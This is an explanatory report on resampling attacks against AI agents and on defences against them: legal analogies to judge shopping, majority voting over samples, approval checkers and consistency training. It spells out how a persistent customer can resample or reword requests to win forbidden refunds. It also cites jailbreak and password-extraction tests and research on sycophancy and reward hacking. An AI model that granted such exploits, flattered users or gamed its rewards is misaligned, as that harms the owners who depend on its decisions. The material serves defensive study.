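Random assignment is much less effective against judge shopping if a plaintiff can see which judge they have drawn, withdraw and file again. If a third of a court's judges are favorable, a plaintiff has a 33% chance of drawing one of them with a single filing, 70% with up to three filings and 87% with up to five. Under the proposed 25% cap, a plaintiff who wanted one particular judge and could refile freely would need as few as four filings on average.

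Some plaintiffs shop for judges in Chicago's federal court, in lawsuits known as Schedule A cases. The owner of a trademark, patent or copyright sues dozens or hundreds of online sellers at once, listing them in an attached schedule, and often asks the judge to freeze their assets. Only some judges allow plaintiffs to combine so many defendants in one case. According to *Judge Shopping & Schedule A (Guest Blog Post)* (Fackrell, 2026), some plaintiffs who draw a skeptical judge drop all the defendants but one, then sue the others in a new case, which the court assigns at random to another judge. Some repeat this until they draw a judge they like.

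Judge shopping can involve many defendants. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge warns law firm that 'judge shopping ain't a thing here'* describes a case in which the plaintiff dropped 213 of 218 defendants and sued the same 213 again. Fackrell reports that the lawyers admitted they expected the first judge to require a larger bond than other judges would. Bloomberg Law's *Ugg Maker, Lawyers Accused of Brazen Trade-Dress Judge Shopping* (2026) reports a Chinese shoe company's allegation that Deckers, which makes Ugg boots, sued 75 companies, dropped 74 after drawing one judge, sued those 74 again, and dropped 73 after drawing another.

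Some plaintiffs defend dropping defendants by saying they do it to comply with each judge's rules about combining them in one case. Judge John Blakey rejected that kind of argument in January 2026, in a case brought by the amplifier maker Marshall. The company had named the same group of defendants in three earlier cases before other judges (Leydig, 2026). Blakey said that if Marshall had good grounds for suing them together, it could have argued the point before any of those judges and appealed if it lost.

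He called the repeated filings a "willful abuse of the judicial process" and dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiff can't bring it again. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Greer Burns Law Firm Sanctioned for "Willfully Abusive" and "Egregious" SAD Scheme Judge-Shopping* (2026) doubts that this will deter anyone, because the law firm suffered no other penalty. An exploiter who risks only losing further attempts will keep trying, like the refund customer whose only penalty is that the shop stops serving them. Personal penalties may deter lawyers more. A federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers who had dropped two lawsuits after both were assigned to him, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge sanctions 3 LGBTQ rights lawyers for 'malignant practice'*.

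These plaintiffs leave before the judge rules, so courts often have no refusal to hold them to. Federal procedure partly addresses this by normally treating a second voluntary dismissal of the same claim as a loss. Plaintiffs may avoid that rule by amending the complaint to drop defendants instead of dismissing the case. An AI agent's owner could face the same problem. If the owner records only final refusals, a customer who sees that the agent is about to refuse can close the session and start again with a clean record.

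John Tharp, another judge in the same court, instead ordered a plaintiff that had dropped defendants to state on the cover sheet of any new case against them that it was related to the first, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *SAD Scheme Lawyers Sanctioned for Judge-Shopping* (2025). The court can then send the new case to the judge who already knows the history. This rule works only if someone can check that plaintiffs follow it. Fackrell notes that some plaintiffs now drop the last defendant too after a short wait, and that because the courts seal so many of these records, it isn't clear whether or how they refile.

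### When choosing a decision-maker is legitimate

Choosing a court is not always abusive. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026) points out that every litigant tries to get a favorable court, and that defendants can respond by objecting to the location or moving a case from state to federal court. Narechania and colleagues report that supporters of forum shopping also say courts that compete for cases improve access and treat litigants better.

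Competition for cases can also distort the law. Klerman and Reilly argue in *Forum Selling* that some judges want more cases, for reasons such as prestige or benefits to the local area, and so have an incentive to favor plaintiffs, who choose the court. Other people's cases also suffer when a popular court fills up. Narechania and colleagues found that the influx of patent suits significantly affected how crowded courts handled unrelated cases.

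The Brennan Center considers it acceptable for litigants to choose a group of judges, but not a particular judge. It compares this to jury selection, where a prosecutor may strike some people from a random pool but may not place particular people on the jury. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* describes judge shopping as too useful to litigants to disappear, and suggests that the only realistic solution may be to let both sides do it.

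One way to limit judge shopping is to let each side strike a judge. Suppose four judges would rule for the plaintiff in 5%, 40%, 50% and 88% of similar cases. If the plaintiff strikes the first judge and the defendant strikes the last, the case goes to one of the two in the middle. Neither side gets an extreme judge, and the plaintiff's average chance only falls from 46% to 45%. A resampling attack lacks this balance because only the exploiter chooses which of the agent's decisions to discard.

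A buyer who compares ten shops rewards the one that can sell most cheaply, because shops may have different costs and each sets its own prices. If the buyer instead collects ten quotes for the same laptop from one agent, the quotes differ only by noise, and choosing the lowest selects the agent's largest mistake in the buyer's favor.

### Credit ratings and audit opinions

Companies that issue bonds or similar securities can ask several credit-rating agencies for a rating and publish only the highest one. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models this practice. In the model, agencies give similar ratings to simple assets, so issuers gain little by shopping. Agencies disagree more about complex assets, so the published ratings of those assets are too high on average, even though each agency's ratings are unbiased.

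The bias grows with the number of ratings the issuer can choose from, as it does for a seller who collects several offers for a laptop. Skreta and Veldkamp found that having investors order the ratings would reduce the bias but could cause the market for ratings to collapse.

The evidence is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) studied structured securities, which are built from pools of loans, and found that those rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. Shopping would produce this pattern, because an issuer may have hidden a worse opinion from another agency. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found the opposite among the top-rated slices of collateralized debt obligations, a type of structured security. Slices with top ratings from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those with a top rating from only one.

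Griffin and colleagues argue that agencies instead catered to issuers by raising their ratings when a competitor was more lenient. This resembles forum selling, since the decision-makers change their standards to attract business. An issuer can shop successfully among honest agencies if they make random errors, just as an exploiter can resample an AI agent until it errs in the exploiter's favor. Catering requires agencies to respond to the shopping, so removing random errors would not stop it.

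Companies can also change auditors in the hope of a cleaner report. Using data on British companies, Lennox (2000) estimated that companies would have received unfavorable reports more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to switch auditors. This suggests that some shopped successfully, by keeping a lenient auditor as well as by leaving a strict one, though the result depends on how well his model predicts these hypothetical reports. Earlier research usually found that a company's report didn't improve after it switched, but Lennox argued that this comparison is misleading because a troubled company might get a bad report from any auditor.

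### From judge to judge in English habeas corpus cases

English law once seemed to openly allow repeated applications for habeas corpus, an order that requires a jailer to justify someone's detention before a court. An act of 1679 authorized several courts, and any individual judge between court terms, to issue the order. The common law gave no right of appeal against a refusal, so a detained person's best hope was to apply to another court or judge.

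In *Eleko v Government of Nigeria* (1928), the Privy Council, which heard appeals from British colonies, confirmed that each High Court judge had to hear an application on its merits even if another judge had already refused it.

In 1959, in a series of cases brought by a prisoner named Hastings, the courts stopped letting applicants go from court to court. Lord Parker, the Lord Chief Justice, reasoned that an act of 1873 had ended the practice by merging the old courts into a single High Court, according to a Fijian judgment published by PacLII. After failing in the High Court's Queen's Bench Division, Hastings took the same evidence and arguments to its Chancery Division. In the Chancery Divisional Court's *In re Hastings (No. 3)* (1959), Justice Harman said that the "ancient but imaginary right" to go from judge to judge during the court term had never existed.

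This left some doubt about applications made outside the term, which Parliament settled the following year. Section 14(2) of the *Administration of Justice Act 1960* (1960) bars a second application for the same person on the same grounds, to any court or judge, unless there is fresh evidence. English courts treat evidence as fresh only if the applicant could not have put it forward the first time, or could not reasonably have been expected to. In a case reported by ZambiaLII (1988), a Zambian judge relied on the rule to dismiss a second application based on the same facts.

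Parliament combined the bar with protection against a mistaken refusal. In criminal cases, the act originally allowed only a Divisional Court, a panel of at least two judges, to refuse an application, though a single judge could order the person's release. The act also gave both sides a right of appeal. The New South Wales Law Reform Commission described applicants going from judge to judge in search of a more merciful one, and concluded that rights of appeal had removed any justification the old practice might have had.

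### How the remedies compare

The legal remedies act on different conditions among the four that resampling needs.

| Remedy | Condition it acts on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | None, since it only prevents a choice of judge at the start | The litigant can withdraw and refile |
| Disclosure of earlier attempts, with the same judge for refiled cases | Each attempt is a new draw | The litigant can hide the connection |
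| Binding refusal | A refusal does not bind the exploiter | The litigant can leave before the ruling |
| Requirement of new evidence | The same, but only if nothing has changed | Someone has to decide what counts as new |
| Appeal by either side | Answers vary, and an acceptance binds the owner | Appeals cost time and money |

The general rule behind binding refusals is res judicata, which prevents the same parties from litigating a claim again after a final decision. The rule harms people whom the first judge wrongly refused. In a hypothetical example, each judge releases 70% of people whose detention is unlawful and 10% of those whose detention is lawful. The judges' errors are independent, and an appeal court decides 90% of cases correctly.

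| Rule | Unlawfully detained people released | Lawfully detained people released |
|---|---|---|
| One binding decision | 70% | 10% |
| Up to five judges, and any release is final | 99.8% | 41% |
| One decision, then an appeal by the detained person only | 97% | 19% |
| One decision, then an appeal by whichever side loses | 90% | 10% |

The old practice of going from judge to judge corrected almost every wrongful refusal to release a detained person, but it also led to the release of many people whose detention was lawful. Someone who thinks unlawful imprisonment is far worse than mistaken release might accept that result. An appeal open only to the detained person is partly like trying another judge, but the appeal court is more accurate. When both sides can appeal, the court corrects both wrongful refusals and wrongful releases.

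Refunds involve lower stakes, and a shop can have a person review the agent's refusals. If the agent grants 90% of valid claims and 2% of forbidden ones, making its refusals final would deny one honest customer in ten a valid refund. If each refused customer can instead ask once for a review, and the reviewer is right 99% of the time, honest customers get 99.9% of valid refunds. An exploiter's chance rises only from 2% to about 3%, far below the 64% they would have with fifty fresh sessions. However, the reviewer has to look at nearly every forbidden request that someone pursues, which may cost more than the refunds on small orders.

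The shop would also need a more lenient rule on new evidence than the English one. A customer who forgot to attach a receipt had it all along, so the receipt would not strictly count as "fresh" and the customer could not ask again. The shop could instead let the customer add the receipt to the original request and have the agent reconsider, with the earlier refusal included in what it reads. An exploiter could then get another decision only by supplying a relevant new document, which the shop can check.

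## Voting over several internal samples

Exploiters succeed by drawing many answers and keeping the one they like. The agent's owner can also draw several answers to each request, without showing them to the customer, and act on the most common one, a method known as self-consistency voting. Voting makes rare mistakes much rarer, but it makes a mistake more likely if the agent already makes it more than half the time.

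### How the vote works

The method comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). A shop using it with five samples would follow three steps.

1. The shop's software sends the customer's request to the model five times, in separate calls and with random sampling, so each call produces its own reasoning.
2. The software extracts the decision from each answer, "grant" or "refuse", and ignores the reasoning.
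3. It counts the decisions and carries out the most common one.

Wang and colleagues expected correct lines of reasoning to reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones. Voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of grade-school math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The method needs decisions that software can count, so it suits a refund decision better than a free-text reply. The shop also has to stop each call before it uses the refund tool, or the first sample to grant the refund would pay it out before the shop counts the votes.

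### The majority formula

Suppose each of n samples independently grants the refund with probability p, and n is odd. The majority grants it with probability

Σ from k = (n + 1)/2 to n of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k samples grant it. With five samples and p = 2%, this is

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.0078%

The customer now needs about 12,900 attempts on average instead of 50. At two cents each, those attempts cost about $258, so a $50 refund is no longer worth pursuing. Three samples would not be enough, because each attempt would still have a 0.12% chance of success and the customer's expected profit would be about $33. For a $500 order, five samples still leave an expected profit of about $242, but seven raise the average cost of success to about $3,750.

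When p is small, the first term is much larger than the others, so the result is close to 10p³. Raising p therefore helps the customer much more with voting than without it. Without voting, a story that raises p from 2% to 20% cuts the average number of attempts from 50 to 5. With five votes, it cuts the average from 12,900 to about 17, and those 17 attempts cost only 35 cents. Voting can stop a customer who repeats a plain request and still fail against one who also uses persuasion.

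Voting has two advantages over lowering the temperature. It works with models that don't accept a temperature setting, and it acts on whole decisions rather than single tokens. For the constructed agent that granted refunds more often at a lower temperature, five votes at temperature 1 would cut the share of sessions with a refund from 36% to about 25%.

### When the majority is wrong

| Chance of a grant per sample | With 5 votes | With 15 votes |
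|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.008% | almost 0% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |
| 90% | 99.1% | almost 100% |

As the last row shows, voting helps honest customers if the agent grants 90% of valid claims. But it also makes common mistakes more frequent. If a particular phrasing leads the agent to misread the return deadline and grant a forbidden refund 60% of the time, five votes raise that to 68%.

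Voting makes the agent give its most common answer to each phrasing more often, but it doesn't remove the differences between phrasings and can widen them. If the agent grants a request 60% of the time for half of all phrasings and 40% of the time for the rest, a majority vote over five samples widens the gap from 20 to 37 percentage points. A customer who picks phrasings at random still succeeds half the time.

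More votes can therefore make an agent less accurate overall. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found this in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* when they tested GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions. On a set of 500 claims to fact-check, accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the number of samples from 2 to 1,000. The model answered one easy claim correctly 67% of the time, so a vote over many samples would get it right. On a hard claim, it gave the correct answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so a vote over many samples would almost always get it wrong.

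To see how the two effects combine, suppose that for 60% of request types, an agent decides correctly in 85% of samples, and for the other 40%, it does so in only 40% of samples. One sample is right 67% of the time. Voting over five samples raises this to 71%, but voting over 25 lowers it to 66%, and with more samples it approaches 60%. This happens because accuracy on the easy types soon gets close to 100%, while accuracy on the hard types keeps falling.

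*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) extends this theory and examines tests with a fixed number of runs per question. Such a test identifies only some features of the mix of easy and hard questions, so an owner can't assume that a good result with five votes will hold with 25.

### Votes that share the same mistake

The majority formula assumes that the samples make mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, five votes carry less information than five independent ones. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives the usual formula for the effective number of votes:

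N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two votes. With ρ = 0.3, eight votes count as about 2.6.

Wording can cause this correlation because all five samples are responses to the same message. If a customer picks wordings at random, ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between wordings. The table covers the three constructed agents from earlier, which all grant a forbidden refund 2% of the time on average but differ in their sensitivity to wording. The last column assumes the customer tries a new wording each time.

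| Chance of a grant per sample | ρ | Effective votes out of five | Chance of a grant after the vote | Average cost of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every wording | 0 | 5 | 0.008% | $258 |
| 20% for one wording in ten, otherwise 0% | 0.18 | 2.9 | 0.58% | $3.45 |
| 100% for one wording in fifty, otherwise 0% | 1 | 1 | 2% | $1 |

Voting doesn't help the last agent, because all five samples give the same answer to any given wording. The effective number of votes also makes the middle agent look safer than it is. An agent with three independent votes would grant the refund 0.12% of the time, but this one grants it 0.58% of the time. The formula describes how much the share of votes varies, which poorly predicts the chance of a rare shared mistake.

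Adding samples can't remove the shared part. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the average vote as

p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

As N grows, this approaches p(1 − p)ρ, which in the refund example is exactly the variance between phrasings.

Using different models can help an owner, but the models often make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When several models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers. Ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 counted as about 3.5 independent ones. The most accurate judges had a higher correlation,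 0.56, and shared errors across providers. A mix of these judges and open-weight models worked best.

### Voting over internal paraphrases

The shop could instead have software rewrite each request in five ways and take one vote on each version. If the rewrites vary as much as the wordings customers might try, each vote has a 2% chance of granting the refund, whatever the customer wrote. Each of the three agents in the table would then grant the refund about 0.008% of the time.

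The rewrites have to replace the customer's wording. If the customer has found the one wording in fifty that always works, and the shop keeps it as one of the five versions, the customer needs only two of the other four votes. That happens about 0.23% of the time, which is enough to make a $50 refund worth pursuing. Rewriting can change the meaning, for example by dropping the purchase date.

A model can make the same mistake however a question is worded. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 reworded versions of financial questions. The models answered about nine in ten questions correctly, but 60% of their errors were highly consistent across versions. Of those consistent errors, 78% were identical in every version. If a model misunderstood a refund policy in this way, its wrong answer would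 win the vote however the shop reworded the request.

Changing the agent's instructions instead of the customer's request may not help either. Nitarach had eight copies of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b vote on each of 50 olympiad-level math problems. With identical instructions, the system solved 39.3 on average. With three mixtures of instructions that suggested different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, it solved 40, 40 and 38. All three scores are within the normal variation between runs, so the experiment shows only that any benefit was probably small. Nitarach goes further and concludes that varied prompts don't work.

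### Whether voting still helps current models

Modern models make fewer mistakes than those of 2022, so a vote has fewer to correct. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that 20 samples improved the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on one set of questions by only 0.4 percentage points, at about 20 times the cost. With 15 samples, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose from 98% to 99.6%, and Loo calls the extra sampling wasteful.

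The relevant figure for an owner worried about resampling is the error rate, which fell from 2% to 0.4%. An exploiter who relied on those errors would need five times as many attempts. The result is uncertain because it depends on at most eight answers, and because Loo had another model choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, offers a more careful test of models that reason before answering. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can run with or without a reasoning passage, so Althoubi compared the same model in both modes. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Matching errors make voting less effective when many wrong answers are possible, as with refund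 amounts. They matter less for a yes-or-no decision, which has only one wrong answer.

Reasoning also reduced the number of problems that the models usually got wrong, by a factor of about 2.7. The two effects roughly canceled out. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, whether or not the models reasoned. On four other sets of questions, it removed about 16% of the reasoning models' errors. Voting would have removed almost all independent mistakes made at a rate of 2%, so most of these models' remaining errors are probably ones they repeat. Althoubi tried giving more weight to confident answers in 280 combinations of method, model and question set, and none reliably beat a plain count.

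Voting works less well with small models on hard questions. Bahuguna drew 64 answers to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered it on 56.6% of the questions, by as much as 47 percentage points. For Llama-3-8B, it lowered accuracy on 65.7% of the questions. An owner who looked only at the average would think voting had helped and miss the requests it had made worse, which an exploiter would look for.

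### Requiring more than a majority

A shop can require more agreement to grant a refund than to refuse one. If all n samples have to grant it, the chance of a refund falls to p^n. The table compares voting rules for five independent samples.

| Votes needed for a grant | Forbidden refund (p = 2%) | Misread deadline (p = 60%) | Valid claim (p = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample only | 2% | 60% | 90% |
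| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 68% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 34% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003% | 7.8% | 59% |

Requiring a unanimous vote denies about four in ten valid claims, so it suits only costly actions where there is a good alternative to denial, such as sending split votes to a member of staff. Requiring four votes out of five is better for ordinary refunds, since honest customers do slightly better than with a single sample. Neither rule stops a persistent customer from exploiting the misread deadline. Even when the vote must be unanimous, such a customer succeeds after about 13 attempts on average, at a cost of 26 cents.

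When there are more than two possible decisions, the most common one may get only two votes out of five. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, tested five-sample voting on math problems with two very small models. The vote replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of prompts, depending on the model and the problems. In 80% to 90% of these cases, the winning answer had no more than two votes. A shop whose agent chooses between several refund amounts should therefore require at least three matching votes before paying a refund.

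### Voting on whether to approve an answer

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) use votes differently. One model call writes a response, and n further calls each vote on whether to approve it. If fewer than k approve, the system discards the response and writes a new one. This can work even when most of the original responses are bad, as long as the voters approve good responses more often than bad ones.

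Let b be the share of bad responses, and let A_b and A_g be the chances that a bad and a good response get at least k approvals. The share of bad responses among those the system accepts is

b × A_b / (b × A_b + (1 − b) × A_g)

Watts and Sokol tested the method with six checkers and a threshold of four. In one test, a customer-service bot built on GPT-3.5 had to protect a password from a prompt designed to extract it. It revealed the password in 22% of responses without checkers and 3.2% with them. In the other test, GPT-4o-mini had to resist a user who insisted on a wrong answer to a math problem. The checkers cut its error rate from 62% to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost. Each test used an old model and a single attack.

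Suppose each checker approves 20% of wrong grants and 95% of correct refusals for the misread deadline, close to the rates in the password test. With the same six checkers, the chance of a forbidden refund falls from 60% to about 2.5%, whereas an ordinary five-sample vote raises it to 68%. A customer could still get the refund in about 40 attempts, for 80 cents. The calculation also assumes that all wrong grants are equally easy to catch. In the password test, the same assumption gave a predicted failure rate of 2.2%, but the actual rate was 3.2%, and Watts and Sokol note that some bad responses pass the checkers more easily than others.

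### Averaging prices

If the agent quotes prices, its samples may rarely match exactly, so the shop should average them instead of taking a vote. The average of n independent quotes has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so averaging 25 quotes cuts the laptop shop's standard deviation from $20 to $4. A reseller who collects a hundred averaged quotes then finds a best price about $10 below the laptop's value, instead of about $50 below.

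Shared errors limit this gain too. Suppose $10 of the standard deviation comes from the customer's wording, which affects all 25 internal quotes equally. Averaging then lowers the total standard deviation only to about $10.60, and a reseller who tries a hundred wordings still finds a price about $27 too low. Averaging over internal paraphrases of the customer's request would also reduce the error from wording. A median is safer than an average if the agent occasionally makes a gross error. One quote of $50 among four of $500 pulls the average down to $410 but leaves the median at $500.

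A trading agent can also look for agreement on the evidence before it decides. In *TRUSTTRADE*, Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026) had several models write separate reports on a stock and split each report into claims. Their software groups claims with similar meanings and numbers, scores each group by how many reports support it and how closely its claims match, and gives less weight to groups with low scores. In simulated trading of Apple, Google and Nvidia shares, this raised the average return from about 10% to 26%, but the largest fall from a peak also grew, from about 3% to 8%.

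Li and colleagues acknowledge that three stocks over short periods are a narrow test, and that the filter can discard correct evidence that only one model found. They measured how well each agent's intermediate decisions matched its final one, but didn't test whether a fresh session would reach the same decision, so their results don't show how well this kind of consensus would resist resampling.

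### When voting is worth the cost

The owner pays for five samples on every request, including those from honest customers. If a sample costs one cent, voting adds four cents per request. It also saves about $1 each time someone asks once for a forbidden $50 refund, so it saves more than it costs if more than about 4% of requests are forbidden, even if nobody resamples. The owner can reduce the cost by drawing the samples one at a time and stopping when three agree. For the refund agent this takes about 3.1 samples on average, although the customer waits longer.

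Voting is a strong defense against rare mistakes that vary from sample to sample, and it complements testing. If the agent makes a mistake 60% of the time, an owner who runs that request five times will miss it in only about 1% of tests. The owner can then correct the policy or add a hard rule before voting makes the mistake more common. The same test would usually miss a mistake that happens 2% of the time, but voting almost eliminates it. Neither method reliably protects against a request that the agent refuses in 49 wordings and always grants in the fiftieth.

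## Training the model to answer consistently

Voting requires several samples for every request. An owner could instead use consistency training, which is done once and teaches a model to give the same answer to inputs that mean the same thing. This can make a rare mistake rarer across many wordings at once. But most methods treat the model's own answer as correct, so if that answer is wrong, training can make the mistake permanent.

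### What the training rewards

Ordinary training scores each answer separately. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some faults only show up when someone compares a model's answers to related inputs, and that training should therefore score answers in groups. They define a consistency function φ, which for two paraphrases x₁ and x₂ equals 0 if the answers y₁ and y₂ match and −1 if they differ. In the simplest version, training maximizes

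ordinary objective + λ × E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

where λ sets how much consistency counts. A stricter version considers only models that meet the consistency condition exactly. Another trains the model toward the closest set of answer probabilities that meets it.

If an agent grants a refund with probability p under both wordings, two sampled answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and the penalty equals that probability. At p = 2% the penalty is 3.9%, and training can reduce it by pushing p toward zero. At p = 60% the penalty is 48%, and small changes reduce it only by raising p toward 100%. Rewarding agreement alone therefore favors whichever answer is already more common, as voting does. An agent that refuses every refund would also incur no penalty, which is why Pres and colleagues keep the ordinary objective in the formula.

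Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, copies the model's answer from one prompt to another. The developer records the model's answer y to a clean prompt, then adds an irrelevant cue, such as the user's own guess. Training minimizes

−log P(y | prompt with the cue)

so the model learns to answer as if the cue were absent. Over many recorded answers, this loss is lowest when both prompts produce the same distribution of answers. If the refund agent grants the plain request 2% of the time, about 2% of the recorded answers will be grants, and the model will learn to copy those too. To lower p itself, the owner has to remove the wrong grants from the training data or record the majority decision from several samples.

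Activation consistency training (ACT) works on activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token. Its loss is the average of

‖h(prompt with the cue) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share. Here h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model.

A developer can also reward a model when its own samples agree. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) does this with entropy, a measure of how spread out the final answers are, which is zero only when all of them match. Low entropy within each language still allows different answers in different languages, so the method replaces entropy with cross-entropy:

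−Σ q(y) × log q̂(y)

where q(y) is the share of samples in one language that give answer y, and q̂(y) is the share in English or in all languages combined. A shop with international customers has the same problem, because a customer can ask again in Spanish.

Rate matching, from Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, works directly on how often a behavior occurs. The developer samples many answers to each prompt and gives each answer the reward

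−(p_x − p_ref) × (T − p_x)

where p_x is the rate of the behavior for that prompt, p_ref is the rate for a reference prompt, and T is 1 if this answer shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. If one wording gets a refund 20% of the time and the reference wording 2%, each grant under the first wording earns −0.144 and each refusal +0.036. Once both rates are 2%, every reward is zero and the training stops changing p. A customer with fifty sessions would still have a 64% chance.

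| Objective | What a perfect score requires | Can p stay at 2%? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between sampled answers to two wordings | One decision in every draw | No |
| BCT | The clean prompt's distribution of answers | Yes, unless the owner filters the recorded answers |
| ACT | The clean prompt's activations | Yes |
| Low entropy within each wording | One decision per wording | No, but wordings can still get different decisions |
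| Rate matching | The same rate for every wording | Yes |

### How well it works against irrelevant cues

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) introduced ACT and compared it with BCT on five Google models. The first tests measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. The researchers trained the models on questions in which the user prefers an incorrect answer, then tested them by suggesting wrong answers to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

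They tried two other kinds of training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to prefer its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the prompt with the cue. The other method trained the models on answers written by an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | DPO | Older model's answers |
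|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 62% | 64% | 72% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% | 80% | 82% | 72% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 74% | 73% | 66% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 80% | 73% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 89% | 87% | 73% | 81% |

BCT and ACT helped most of the models substantially, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest, improved by only about three points with BCT. BCT had little effect on accuracy on the unmodified questions, but training on the older model's answers cut Gemini's accuracy from 90% to 66%. This supports training a model on its own current answers.

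The second set of tests used jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. On one benchmark, BCT reduced the success rate of these attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT reduced it only to 52.2%. Irpan and colleagues trained only on examples where the model had refused the clean request, so the recorded answers were all refusals.

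BCT produced the larger gain but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Gemini had answered 98% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, and this fell to 73% after BCT and to 95% after ACT. Irpan and colleagues point out that ordinary users rarely send such requests, and that developers normally add training examples to prevent over-refusal. A shop would need to add examples of valid refund claims that look like forbidden ones, such as a late return of a faulty item.

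The training pairs also have to keep the facts of the request the same. If a pair gives the same answer to a request with a receipt and one without, the agent may learn to ignore receipts. Pres and colleagues' framework also covers pairs whose answers should differ in a particular way. For example, a shop could pair a return on day 30, which the agent should grant, with the same return on day 31, which it should refuse.

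### Wordings outside the training data

Customers will use wordings that the owner never included in training. Imran and colleagues studied whether training generalizes beyond the cases it covers. They trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, to ignore one type of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and then tested them on that cue and five others, using much harder questions.

BCT reduced the influence of the training cue on both models. It also reduced the average influence of the five new cues on Llama, but not on GPT-OSS-20B, mainly because it made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to stick to a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation. Rate matching reduced the average influence of the new cues on both models. It used 64 training questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but needed 256 sampled answers per question.

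These comparisons don't separate the cue's effect from random sampling, which matters for resampling. Imran and colleagues counted how often a model's answer switched when they added the cue, using one sampled answer with it and one without. Some answers would have switched anyway, as they acknowledge.

A low average p over new wordings also isn't enough when the customer can choose the wording. Suppose training reduces the refund agent's p from 2% to 0.1% for 99 out of 100 wordings, but raises it to 10% for the other one. The average falls to about 0.2%, so a customer who picks wordings at random needs about 500 attempts, which cost $10. Once someone posts the bad wording online, the next customer needs about ten attempts, which cost 20 cents.

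### When the model learns its own mistake

Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe if it already behaves badly on clean prompts. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this risk with seven training methods. They trained open-weight models to misbehave in a specific way, then applied consistency training and measured whether the misbehavior became more or less common.

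The training reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring of its work, more often than it reduced sycophancy. Reward hacking became less common in 63% of runs, compared with only 25% for sycophancy. On average, BCT lowered the rate of reward hacking by 48.5 percentage points but raised the rate of sycophancy by 10 points. ACT lowered reward hacking by 55.2 points and raised sycophancy by 18.8.

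This doesn't contradict the results of Irpan and colleagues, who started with models that usually answered the clean prompts well. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the answers they produced for training were often sycophantic too. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes erratic misbehavior and strengthens stable misbehavior. Their reward-hacking models used many different tricks, while the sycophantic ones nearly always praised and confirmed the user's answer.

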